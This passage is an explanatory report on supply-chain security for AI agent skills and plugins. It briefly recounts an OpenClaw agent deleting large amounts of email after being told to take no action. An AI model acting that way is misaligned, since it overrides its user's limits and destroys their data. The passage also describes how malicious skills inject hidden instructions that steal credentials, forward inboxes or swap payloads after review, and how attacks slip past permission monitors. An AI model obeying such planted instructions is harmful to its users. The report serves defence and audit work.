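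Earlier permission systems had the opposite problem. Pandey and colleagues' review of previous research notes that developers of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills usually asked for more access than they needed. Those platforms blocked any access that software had not requested, so a developer who forgot a permission would soon find a feature broken, while one who requested too many might never notice. Skill authors get no such feedback, because a skill works equally well whether its permission list is complete, partial or missing.

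Skills on ClawHub declared their tools more often than those on skillsmp, but less accurately. Among skills with readable frontmatter, 17.7% listed tools on ClawHub and 9.9% did on skillsmp, but 88% of ClawHub's lists understated the bundle's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp. Test runs also found omissions. Of the 91 declaring skills that used a comparable capability while running, 54 used one that their authors had not listed.

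A gap between description and behaviour can also indicate malice. *Do Not Mention This to the User* compared the public descriptions of 157 confirmed malicious skills with what the skills did, and found that 115 (73%) did something a reader could not have inferred from the description, most often contacting an undocumented network address. The paper calls this comparison the most productive single check for malicious skills, and argues that benign developers have no reason to hide what a skill does.

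Carelessness weakens that argument. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill worked as intended but also accepted commands through Telegram, which its author had not properly disclosed. The paper attributes this to poor disclosure rather than malice. An undisclosed connection is a good reason to read a skill closely, but it is weak evidence that the author is malicious.

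Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces generate a capability profile from each bundle instead of relying on skill authors. An assessor could sign the profile and tie it to the exact version inspected. They have not built such a system. A profile would inform users but would not restrict the skill unless a host enforced it.

### Why reading and running give different results

Pandey and colleagues compared the skills flagged by their static analysis, which reads a bundle without running it, with those flagged by detonation. They did this separately for threat (evidence of malicious intent) and risk (serious exposure, whatever the intent).

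| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Detonation only | 33 | 708 |

The two methods agreed on only 11 of the 336 skills that either flagged as a threat. Much of the disagreement comes from what each can observe. Static analysis covers code that a test run never reaches, but the reader has to infer what that code would do. Detonation shows what happened, but only for the inputs and the few minutes that the tester chose. For example, static analysis reported unvetted third-party components in 703 skills and detonation in one, because a reader can see a careless line about a dependency even when nothing uses it. Detonation reported more skills with harm that could spread beyond the component where it began (730, against 526 for static analysis).

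The kind of threat in the sample probably widened the gap. The most common kind was an openly offensive security tool. A model can recognise such a tool from its text, but a short run in an empty sandbox may give it nothing to attack.

The 33 skills that only detonation flagged as threats are weak evidence. Detonation reported three kinds of threat, and the researchers already knew that two of them produced false alarms. Most tests also had no control run without the skill. In the smaller group that had one, the agent used a shell and read environment variables in every control run. An auditor who sees either action in a test therefore can't attribute it to the skill from that test alone, which is why the fourth step of an audit needs a run without the skill.

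Detonation did much better on risk, finding 708 skills that static analysis had missed, about a fifth of the total. An auditor with time for only one method should probably read the bundle, since that covers more of what the skill could do. But running the skill can reveal where data goes, which a reader may miss in a large bundle.

### How reliable the measurements are

When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict. Most of the changes were in skills that were already suspect and scored close to a threshold, so a "suspicious" verdict could easily change on a second scan. The researchers estimate that benign labels are about 98% consistent.

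A stable verdict can still be wrong, so a better check is the hand-read sample of 140 benign skills, in which the readers found no missed threats. If a fraction *m* of all benign verdicts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 140 would be (1 − *m*)^140, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.1%. The sample therefore gives reasonable confidence that the miss rate is below 2.1%. Even so, 2.1% of the 5,971 benign skills is about 125, which would be a sizeable addition to the 338 that the scan flagged.

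There is no matching figure for false alarms. Human review of the flagged skills was incomplete at the time of writing and covered only one marketplace. Nobody outside the project can check the labels, because Metano Labs has not released the bundles, the scoring rules or the prompts. Metano Labs builds and operates the scanner and employs three of the five authors. The authors disclose this interest and acknowledge that only they have checked the results.

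The declaration counts are the most reliable, because checking whether a field is empty takes no judgement. The capability shares depend on readings by Haiku 4.5, a small model that a stronger one might well correct. The threat rate depends on a score and a threshold that the company chose.

### Studies that looked for malicious skills

The 5.4% threat rate is close to an earlier figure that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. They collected 42,447 skills in December 2025, analysed 31,132 of them with pattern rules and language models, and found a high-severity pattern, such as obfuscated code or credential harvesting, in 5.2% of those analysed. Pandey and colleagues call the similarity weak evidence, which seems right because both figures come from automated tools.

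Liu and colleagues found that 26.1% of skills contain at least one vulnerability, but their definition covers deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that merely could enable harm, and they acknowledge that their tool cannot reliably tell these apart. For example, a dependency without a fixed version counts as a vulnerability. Skills that bundled scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability as skills with instructions only, which is consistent with a runtime adding risk. The researchers had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. Some may have been removed because they were malicious, so the rates could be too low.

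*Do Not Mention This to the User*, by some of the same researchers, applied a much stricter test for calling a skill malicious. The team used pattern rules and GPT-5.2 to select 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380. They ran each one in a container for up to 60 seconds at a time, with fake credentials planted inside, and recorded network traffic, file access and system calls. At least one warning sign appeared in 762 skills. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it so, which left 157. The registries later removed all 157.

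The strict standard explains why 157 is 0.16% of the collection while the other two studies report about 5%. A skill that looked suspicious but did nothing harmful during the test did not count. The researchers checked a sample of 413 such skills by hand and concluded that 93.2% contained harmful code that the test had not activated. Taken literally, that would mean thousands of malicious skills. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most of the 605 skills that showed a warning sign but failed review were benign tools. The true number is probably well above 157, but the paper doesn't establish how far above.

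The study gives auditors a strong reason to read a skill's prose as carefully as its code. Of the 632 problems the researchers labelled in the 157 skills, 84% were in SKILL.md and 8.5% were in script files, so a scanner that examined only the Python would have missed most of them.

One publisher released 85 of the 157 skills, using a shared template to imitate a different brand in each. Zhao and colleagues found even greater concentration among publishers on ClawHub. Their scanner selected 2,473 skills from a snapshot of 66,157 taken on 20 April 2026, and they confirmed 627 as malicious after detonation and manual review. Two publishers accounted for 88% of those. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry. Counts like these depend on a few busy campaigns and how quickly registries remove them, so they are a poor basis for estimating the risk from a skill by an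 unknown author.

### Scanners flag different skills

Most users will rely on a marketplace's scanner rather than audit a skill themselves. Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions collected from ClawHub on 31 May 2026. The first, VirusTotal, checks files against dozens of antivirus engines. The second uses a set of pattern rules to look for dangerous code and exposed secrets. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive authority.

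Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, and 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468, or 0.69% of the collection. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either one were flagged by both.

That last figure overstates some of the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal 5,225, so their overlap could have been at most 16%, even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill VirusTotal did. VirusTotal and the pattern rules make a fairer comparison because they flagged similar numbers of skills, 5,225 and 4,434, but they had only 586 in common. After correcting for chance, Koc and colleagues found that every pair of scanners agreed only slightly better than random.

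The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills ClawHub's own review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 the review judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. An antivirus engine recognises known malware but does not assess whether a note-taking skill should read a user's email. SkillSpector assesses that kind of access, but it does not observe what the skill does when it runs. For 50 of the malicious skills, no scanner raised a flag, and the review relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

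ClawHub's verdicts come from a language model, not people, so the study measures agreement between tools and cannot show which tool was right. Employees of NVIDIA and of the OpenClaw Foundation, which is connected to the registry, wrote the study. It concludes that a registry should not base its decisions on one scanner alone, which goes against any interest NVIDIA might have in presenting SkillSpector as sufficient.

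### How many malicious skills detectors catch

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires skills already known to be malicious or benign. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular benign ones. They took 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and 27 from existing tools' test files. The other 3,214 are skills they generated that passed a check in a sandbox. The table gives results for five of the 12 detector configurations they tested.

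| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged (of 4,000) |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent), language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan, rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal, antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

Detectors that use a language model catch most malicious skills but raise many false alarms, because installing a helper program or requesting a token can be either a normal step or an attack. Detectors that flag a skill only when they find a definite sign of malice rarely flag harmless skills, but they miss most malicious ones.

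Half the skills in this test are malicious, a far higher share than on a real marketplace. Let *p* be the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the share of those that a detector catches, and *f* the share of benign skills that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is then *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Suppose 10 of a marketplace's 1,000 skills are malicious. At the rates in the table, the Sentry scanner would catch all or nearly all of the 10 but also flag about 232 benign skills, so only about one flag in 25 would be correct. VirusTotal would catch two of the 10 and flag about one benign skill. The Sentry scanner's false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary skills, since the benign set consists of popular ones, which tend to do more. Even so, a flag from a sensitive detector is better used to prompt a human review than to block the skill.

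The choice of test set also changes which detector looks best. On the 703 skills collected from public sources, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, four times its rate on the full benchmark. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, most of which delivered malware of a kind that antivirus engines detect well. VirusTotal caught only 9.1% of the 33 publicly collected skills that stole credentials. A company that chose a scanner based only on the public samples would be well protected against one campaign but poorly protected against credential theft.

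Several detectors did worse when the harm was in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on malicious instructions. Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of the instruction-based skills, and its weakness is false alarms. These detailed results in *MalSkillBench* do not support the claim in its abstract that the strongest detector collapses on instruction attacks.

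A scanner's detection rate also depends on the model it uses. Zhao and colleagues ran AI-Infra-Guard with five models on 117 malicious skills, and it caught between 61.5% and 94.0% of them. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to the scanner and model that were tested together.

Newer work suggests that detectors improve when they compare a skill's behaviour with its purpose. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a small model that can run on a local machine. The model first identifies the capabilities a skill's stated task requires, then judges whether there is a good explanation for any others. On *MalSkillBench*, it caught 86.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 5% of the benign ones. On a different benchmark, removing the first stage reduced the share caught from 96.1% to 29.2%. A stronger model might depend less on that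 stage, but the result supports comparing capabilities with the task, as a permission audit does.

Ou and colleagues' system caught 73.7% of the 157 skills from *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Most of its remaining errors involved malicious skills whose sensitive actions seemed consistent with their stated purpose. The researchers say this is partly because no static audit can detect risks that appear only when a skill runs.

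### Payloads that arrive after the audit

Some risks arise only after the audit. A skill's behaviour depends on its bundle, the environment in which it runs, and the replies that servers send while it is running. Static analysis examines the bundle. Detonation runs the skill and records its behaviour for one or a few combinations of environment and replies. If the skill downloads code or instructions, whoever controls the server can change them after the audit without changing any file in the bundle. Neither method can examine a reply that no server has sent yet, so a better model or a longer test would not help.

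Detonation can miss a payload even when a server is already sending it. Pandey and colleagues ran their sandboxes with no open egress, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* did not forward outgoing traffic. Both precautions protect outsiders from live malware, but the record may then show that a skill tried to download something and not what it would have received.

An auditor can still establish how much the skill depends on *r*. A currency converter that accepts only a plausible number from its server depends on *r* very little. If the converter also installs the current version of its currency library on every run, *r* includes a program, and an audit of the bundle covers only part of the code that will run. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency left at least one without a fixed version. For those skills, even a careful audit describes only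 the packages available on the day of the test.

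## Making sure the reviewed version is the one that runs

An approval covers only what the reviewer inspected, and whatever a skill downloads may change afterwards. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* gives the example of a Python script that lists the packages it needs in a comment, without versions. When an agent runs the script with uv, the tool reads the comment and installs the current release of each package. SafeDep, which makes a scanner for such risks, does not consider this a flaw in uv, because authors can specify versions.

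Approval applies only if the bytes that run are identical to those the reviewer approved. Comparing hashes can test this for files in the bundle, but content behind a link needs other measures.

### Three cases in which content changed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR placed a skill for building landing pages in a popular marketplace repository. The skill linked to a page on a domain that AIR controlled, and during the review the link led to genuine documentation. AIR changed the page after people had installed the skill, and agents that followed the new version ran a script from AIR. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, The Hacker News reported. Every scanner AIR tried had marked the skill safe.

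AIR, which was launching a skill marketplace at the time, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The method is easier to confirm than that figure. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file, which was still online in September, and found no malicious line in it.

The second case was a criminal campaign. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a look-alike repository. The copies were clean when the registry skills.sh first showed installs for them on 5 July 2026, but turned malicious on 11 July. Agents that followed the altered instructions could run a program that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, reported the skills in early August, and the platforms removed them within 12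 hours.

By then the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller, because the counters do not track unique users, the total adds up several skills that refer to one another, and some installs date from before the skills turned malicious.

The third case may not have involved a dishonest skill author. People who write documentation often make up a web address as an example, and if nobody owns the domain, anyone can register it later. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the company Manifold Security had found such domains in 349 skills and 359,000 files on GitHub. The domains redirected some visitors to scams but hid the redirects from others, a technique called cloaking, so a reviewer who opened the link might have seen nothing wrong.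 The count of skills does not show how many agents visited the addresses. Authors can avoid the problem by using the domains that internet standards reserve for examples, which nobody can register.

### Pinning a skill to a commit

Pinning fixes a skill to one exact version. Developers usually keep skills in Git, which records each saved state of a repository as a commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a short value computed from the commit's data (40 characters in most repositories). The hash depends on every file in the commit, so changing one file produces a new commit with a different hash.

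A name such as `main` or `v1.0.0` is a weaker reference, since the repository's owner can point it to another commit. Claude Code plugins are packages that can contain skills and other components. Red Hat (2026) notes that reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterwards.

Red Hat attributes this to a complete lack of version pinning, which seems too broad. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that a marketplace's catalogue can, but need not, pin a plugin to a full commit hash. GitHub offers the same option for Copilot's command-line tool and describes pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". With a pinned install, an owner who rewrites the repository's history or moves a tag or branch should not be able to change what users receive.

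A pin in a catalogue guards against changes by the plugin's author, but the marketplace can still move the pin when it updates the catalogue. Users who rely on the marketplace's pin therefore also rely on its reviews. An organisation that wants to run only versions it has reviewed itself has to keep its own record of approved commits.

In the Paperclip case, users who pinned the skills on 5 July would have kept the clean files. Malicious code entered another part of the repository on 6 July, so pinning in the next few days would have been safe only if the agent never ran the software stored beside the skills. Anyone who first pinned the skills on 12 July would have kept the malicious version. Pinning also doesn't verify that a repository belongs to the company it appears to come from.

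AIR's demonstration would have worked against a pinned skill, because the skill's own files never changed.

### Checking the files on disk

A commit pin determines which version a host application should download. It does not detect changes made later on the user's computer, for example by another program that can write to the skills folder. To catch those, the host or the user has to hash the files again and compare the hashes with the reviewer's record.

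SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal characters. Suppose a bundle includes a text file with a single sentence, and someone adds a full stop after the review:

| Content of the file | Start of its SHA-256 hash | Result of the check |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 | It matches the record, so the skill may load |
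| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 | It does not match, so the host refuses to load the skill |

Adding one character to the file produces a completely different hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows that the file has changed, but not where, how much, or whether the change is harmful, so a corrected typo fails the check just as a line that steals passwords would.

Nobody knows a practical way to alter a file while keeping its SHA-256 hash. Git's 40-character hashes use an older function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now detects that attack, but separately recording a SHA-256 hash is an easy extra precaution.

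The record should list every file in the bundle. A skill passes only if each listed file is present with the right hash and the folder contains nothing else, because an agent can open an extra file as easily as a reviewed one. In the Paperclip campaign, the harmful command was in a secondary setup document, so checking only SKILL.md, the main skill file, might have missed it.

The record also has to be stored where the skill cannot write, or someone who changes a file can replace its hash too. Checking each time the skill loads is better than checking only at installation. Hashing a bundle of text files and small scripts takes a fraction of a second.

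### Plugin4Shell and unverified pins

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents installed pinned plugins. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. An attacker could therefore supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. The attacker needed control of the repository of a plugin the user had installed, but the user did not have to click on anything.

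To fix this, the client identifies the commit on disk after the download and stops if it differs from the pin. Clients should have done this from the start, and *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a one-line fix.

| Client | Fixed version | Status |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic released it on 16 June and confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
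| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix in the changelog on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring the tool and told AIR in August that it would not patch it |

AIR has a commercial interest in this subject. Its main product is a firewall that evaluates skills and plugins (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*), and the disclosure promotes AIR's own marketplace as unaffected. But an entry on verifying plugin commits in OpenAI's public changelog for Codex 0.146.0 independently supports the account.

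A pin protects a user only if the client verifies it, and a claim in the documentation is weak evidence that it does. GitHub described pinned installs as immune to changes in the repository, but AIR found Copilot vulnerable.

AIR argues that no marketplace can fully solve the problem, because the client turns a pin into files. An organisation can still reduce its exposure by copying reviewed plugins into its own repository and installing them only from there, so that the original author has no control over the source. This is probably the most practical defence for anyone whose client has no fix.

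### Lockfiles for Python packages

Pinning a skill's own files does not pin the packages its scripts install. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, almost all the skills with dependencies had at least one that was unpinned.

A lockfile lists an exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need, and can store a hash for each file. In hash-checking mode, Python's standard installer, pip, rejects any download whose hash is not on the list and any package that the list does not mention. The tool uv can create a lockfile for a single script, which suits skills because many contain only one or two scripts.

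The hash detects a different file supplied under the same version number, as might happen with a company's internal package server. A lockfile also keeps out later releases, good or bad. Users with a lockfile from before November 2026 would not have received the two poisoned releases of Microsoft's agent package.

The installation command has to use the lockfile. If SKILL.md tells the agent to install a library by name, the agent may fetch the latest release even when a lockfile is in the same folder. An auditor should check the installation instructions as well as the lockfile.

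Lockfiles can cover skills as well as packages. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, which stores hashes for the configuration of servers that connect agents to outside tools. Bhardwaj's own system, SkillFortify, also records each skill's trust score and the result of an automated analysis. It finds compatible versions for a 1,000-node network in a median of 27 milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle.

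If the analysis of a skill is wrong, a lockfile that stores the result will preserve the mistake. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, but its reported F1 score of 96.15% implies that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones.

### Bundling content instead of linking to it

A skill author can avoid the problem in AIR's demonstration by copying the documentation into the skill's `references/` folder. The reviewer then reads the same text the agent will read, and the hash check covers it.

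A bundled copy of documentation will go out of date, which matters for a young product whose commands change every month. The author has to update it periodically and submit the new version for review. Some documentation licences also forbid copying. A script can download a large file that rarely changes, such as a table of country codes, and compare its hash with one stored in the bundle. This does not work for a link that the agent follows by itself, because nothing makes the agent check the page before reading it.

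Hoppe concludes that the best protection is to write skills oneself. This avoids relying on an unknown author, but what runs can still differ from what was reviewed. If a home-made skill sends the agent to an outside page, whoever controls that page can change it after the review.

### Data that must change every day

Some content cannot have a fixed hash because it changes. If a reviewer recorded the hash of Monday's exchange rates, the currency converter would reject Tuesday's. Without the check, the converter would accept any reply, including a false rate.

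The remedy is to pin the script and keep a range check on the reply. The script can compare each new rate with the last one it accepted. If the last rate was 160 yen to the euro, a limit of 10% allows anything from 144 to 176. The script should ask the user about a rate outside that range instead of discarding it, because large jumps can be real, as when the Swiss franc rose by more than 10% in a day in January 2015.

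An encrypted connection helps the script confirm that it has reached the right server, and a digital signature on the rates would show that the provider issued them, but neither shows that the rates are correct. A false rate of 170 would pass all these checks and give the user a wrong answer. The range check can only limit the size of the error.

### Signed audit statements

Users who rely on someone else's audit need to know which files it covered. An attestation is a signed statement about one artifact, such as a skill bundle or a package file. The auditor writes down the artifact's hash, the checks and the results, then signs the statement with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the auditor signed exactly that text.

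A host that required attestations would take three steps before loading a skill:

1. Compute the hash of the bundle on the disk.
2. Find a statement that contains this hash, and verify its signature with a key that the user trusts.
3. Compare the results in the statement with the user's policy, for example that a skill may contact one named server and read no credentials.

If anyone has altered the bundle since the audit, the hash from the first step won't appear in any statement, and the host refuses the skill.

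Parts of this system already exist for ordinary software. Sigstore lets developers sign packages without managing a long-term key, and the SLSA framework grades the evidence about a package's build process. Bhardwaj's SkillFortify uses both ideas in its trust scores and has lockfile fields for attestations, but it does not yet sign anything.

An auditor's signed statement has to cover the file that users install. Zenity Labs found that one Python package in the Paperclip campaign had harmless-looking public source code, while the published package contained a program for stealing credentials. An auditor who reviewed and signed only the repository would have missed that program.

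A signature proves who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is correct. An auditor may discover a mistake after signing, even though the bundle and its hash haven't changed. Attestations therefore need an expiry date or a way for the auditor to withdraw them.

### A new audit after every change

When a hash check fails, the skill should stay off until someone has reviewed the change. The Hacker News likewise advises defenders to re-check skills whenever anything changes and to get new ones through a single source they control. The reviewer can start with the differences between the two versions, which are often short, but also has to read any unchanged instructions that use a changed script.

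A skill needs another review when its owner changes, even if every hash still matches. AIR reports that attackers hijacked 925 skills already in use by taking over their repositories, and that this affected 134,000 agents. A verified pin would have kept the old files in place, but the user should know about a new owner before accepting the next update. The same applies when a domain that the skill contacts changes owner.

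Automatic updates bypass the user's review. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool updates plugins from its built-in marketplace at the start of each session in a trusted folder, unless the user switches this off. Marketplaces that users add themselves update automatically only if the user or an administrator has allowed it, and a project's settings cannot turn the feature on.

### The cost of pinning

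Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. If the currency library's maintainers fix a security flaw, a converter with a lockfile keeps using the flawed version until someone updates the lockfile.

Waiting a fixed number of days before installing any new release protects a user if the release is malicious and someone discovers this during the wait. But if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the user stays exposed until they install it.

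Researchers spotted the Paperclip campaign's two malicious Python packages within about two hours of publication, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. The malicious skills went unreported for three weeks, so even a two-week wait would not have been enough. One campaign is a poor basis for choosing *d*, but it suggests that short delays work better for packages on PyPI, which many people monitor, than for skills.

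Delaying updates is harder to justify for the host application. Claude Code users who installed updates promptly had the Plugin4Shell fix three months before AIR disclosed the flaw. Digital Matters found nine release notes for version 2.1.179, on matters such as connection drops and scrolling, but none mentioned the pin check, so users who relied on the notes to decide when to update would not have known about the fix. It makes sense to update the host automatically, since the user already trusts its vendor for the whole session, and to pin skills and packages from less familiar authors.

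Pinned packages need regular maintenance. Because a lockfile contains exact versions, a tool can compare them with public lists of known vulnerabilities and alert the maintainer. The maintainer can then update the affected package, review the changes and record the new hashes, which may take less than an hour for a small package.

Fewer dependencies mean less of this work. Python's standard library can download an exchange rate and multiply by it, so the converter's author could remove the currency library and pin only the skill's own files.

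## Permission rules enforced while a skill runs

Pinning keeps a skill's files as the reviewer saw them, but it doesn't limit what the skill does with its access. Limiting that requires a check that is enforced while the skill runs and doesn't depend on the model's judgement. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, describes a case with no such check. Summer Yue of Meta AI asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox without taking any action, and the agent deleted large amounts of email before someone killed the process. A rule that blocked every deletion would have saved the email, whatever the model decided.

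### How a reference monitor works

A reference monitor is a program that checks every request other software makes for a protected resource. Security researchers have used the term since the early 1970s. The software must have no way around the monitor and no way to alter it, and the monitor should be small enough for people to verify. For an agent's tool calls, it works in four steps:

1. The host application pauses the call before anything happens.
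2. The monitor maps the call to a capability and a target, such as "read a file" and the path of that file.
3. It compares both with the grant, which lists what the user or an administrator has allowed.
4. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Because of the mapping, one set of rules can work on several hosts, even if they call the same tool by different names.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described two principles in 1975 that apply to the comparison. Under complete mediation, the monitor checks every access, so approval to read one file does not carry over to the next. Under fail-safe defaults, it refuses anything that no rule allows. A forgotten rule then breaks a feature, which someone will notice, rather than leaving a hidden security hole.

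### A manifest for the currency converter

A manifest is a machine-readable list of the permissions a skill asks for. The currency converter's could be short:

| Capability | Limited to | Effect |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Run a program | The bundled conversion script | Allow |
| Connect to a server | The exchange-rate server | Allow |
| Read a file | The skill's own folder | Allow |
| Read a file | Spreadsheets in the current project | Ask the user |
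| Write a file | One output file | Allow |
| Anything else | | Refuse |

Suppose the user accepts this manifest as the grant and asks how much 1,200 euros is in yen. The agent sends the host a call to run the conversion script. The monitor maps the call to "run a program" with the script as its target, finds the matching line and lets the script start.

Suppose the agent has read a web page with a hidden instruction and calls its file tool to open the folder of login keys. The monitor maps this call to "read a file". Two lines cover reading files, but neither includes that folder, so the monitor refuses the call. The refusal does not depend on detecting the hidden instruction.

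The line about servers is harder to enforce. If the agent calls a web-fetching tool, the monitor can check the address. But a monitor that checks only tool calls misses any connection the script opens from inside Python, just as a Claude Code rule against `curl` does. A rule that permits running Python therefore needs to be backed by operating-system limits.

### How SkillGuard applies permissions

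Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built and tested a monitor of this kind. It uses hooks, which are points where a host lets outside software run before or after an event such as a tool call. The researchers did not have to modify the agents, only match each host's tool names to SkillGuard's list of capabilities.

Each skill has a manifest in JSON, a common text format for structured data. An entry names a capability and one of three effects:

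- **Allow** lets a matching action go ahead.
- **Confirm** puts it to the user, who can allow it once, allow it for the session or deny it.
- **Deny** blocks it.

An entry can also have constraints, such as a permitted folder or a pattern of forbidden commands. Session approval keeps the original entry's constraints, so approving writes to one folder does not allow writes everywhere. SkillGuard combines the manifests with the workspace's default rules and the user's approvals.

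The paper is inconsistent about whether SkillGuard blocks actions not declared in any manifest or asks the user about them. In the experiments, it blocked them.

SkillGuard handles shell commands differently, because a single command can read files, install packages and contact a server. When the rules allow a command, a second, read-only agent examines the command and any workspace scripts it refers to. This agent lists the capabilities the command will need, and SkillGuard checks each one against the rules. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

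Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for editing Word documents. An attacker has added an instruction to run a backup script that would send the document to an outside server. The second agent reads the script and finds that it posts data to the web. The skill's manifest does not list that capability, so SkillGuard blocks the script before it starts.

This partly solves the problem with "run Python", but it relies on a language model to read the code. A model can misread a long or disguised script, and it cannot read code that the script has not yet downloaded.

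A monitor built on hooks is also vulnerable to tampering. A script that runs with the user's full access may be able to edit the file that enables the hooks. SkillGuard has separate permissions for changing policies and hooks, but if the second agent misses such a change in a script, only the operating system can prevent it.

### Does the permission list cover real skills?

To test whether their list of permissions was complete, Pan and colleagues collected 1,260 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP, 20 from each of its 63 categories. Half were the most starred in their category and half were chosen at random. Two of the researchers then marked every instruction to act on a specific resource, without consulting the list.

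They found such instructions in 784 skills, with 1,408 mentions of resources in all. Files made up 26% of the mentions, source code 17% and outside services 9%. All but one mention fit one of the 21 resource types the researchers had defined beforehand, which the paper reports as 99.93% coverage.

The figure shows that the vocabulary is broad enough for what authors write in their skills, but not that a manifest written in it would be accurate or narrow. A vocabulary with "any resource" as its only entry would score 100%. The marking also relied on the skills' text, so it would miss anything a skill does that its text doesn't mention.

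### What SkillGuard stopped

The main experiment used 50 test cases from SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with copies containing an added attack. Each case had two malicious versions. In the contextual version, the harmful instruction looked like an ordinary part of the work, while in the obvious version it was blunt. Three agents ran every version with and without SkillGuard, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each attack and each legitimate task had succeeded.

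| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 108 → 100 of 124 |

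Each cell shows the figure without SkillGuard, then the figure with it. The last column comes from the runs with contextual attacks.

SkillGuard helped most with Codex, where it stopped about three-quarters of the contextual attacks that would otherwise have worked. Codex also had the largest drop in legitimate tasks completed. It completed eight fewer, a fifth of its total, which the paper calls a slight decrease. This was probably because some manifests left out a capability the task needed.

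The Claude Code results show little about SkillGuard's effect, because only five of 100 attacks succeeded without it. Pan and colleagues attribute the low number partly to the model's caution and partly to its failure to finish complicated tasks, including harmful ones. All three agents used small, inexpensive models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex's running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds because it tended to replan after a refusal, while Claude Code's fell from 338 to 193 seconds because it tended to stop.

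### Why so many attacks still worked

With SkillGuard, successful contextual attacks fell from 53 to 31, and obvious ones from 55 to 27. SkillGuard stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so it is useful as one layer of defence but far too weak to be the only one.

Pan and colleagues found that successful attacks typically fell into two groups. Some reused a permission the skill legitimately had. In one case, an email skill contained an added instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The manifest already included the necessary permissions, because forwarding needs the same ones as sending.

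Other attacks changed only the content of the work. One contained an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document the user had asked the agent to edit. The agent read and wrote the same file with the same permissions as in a normal edit, so it broke no rule that the monitor enforced.

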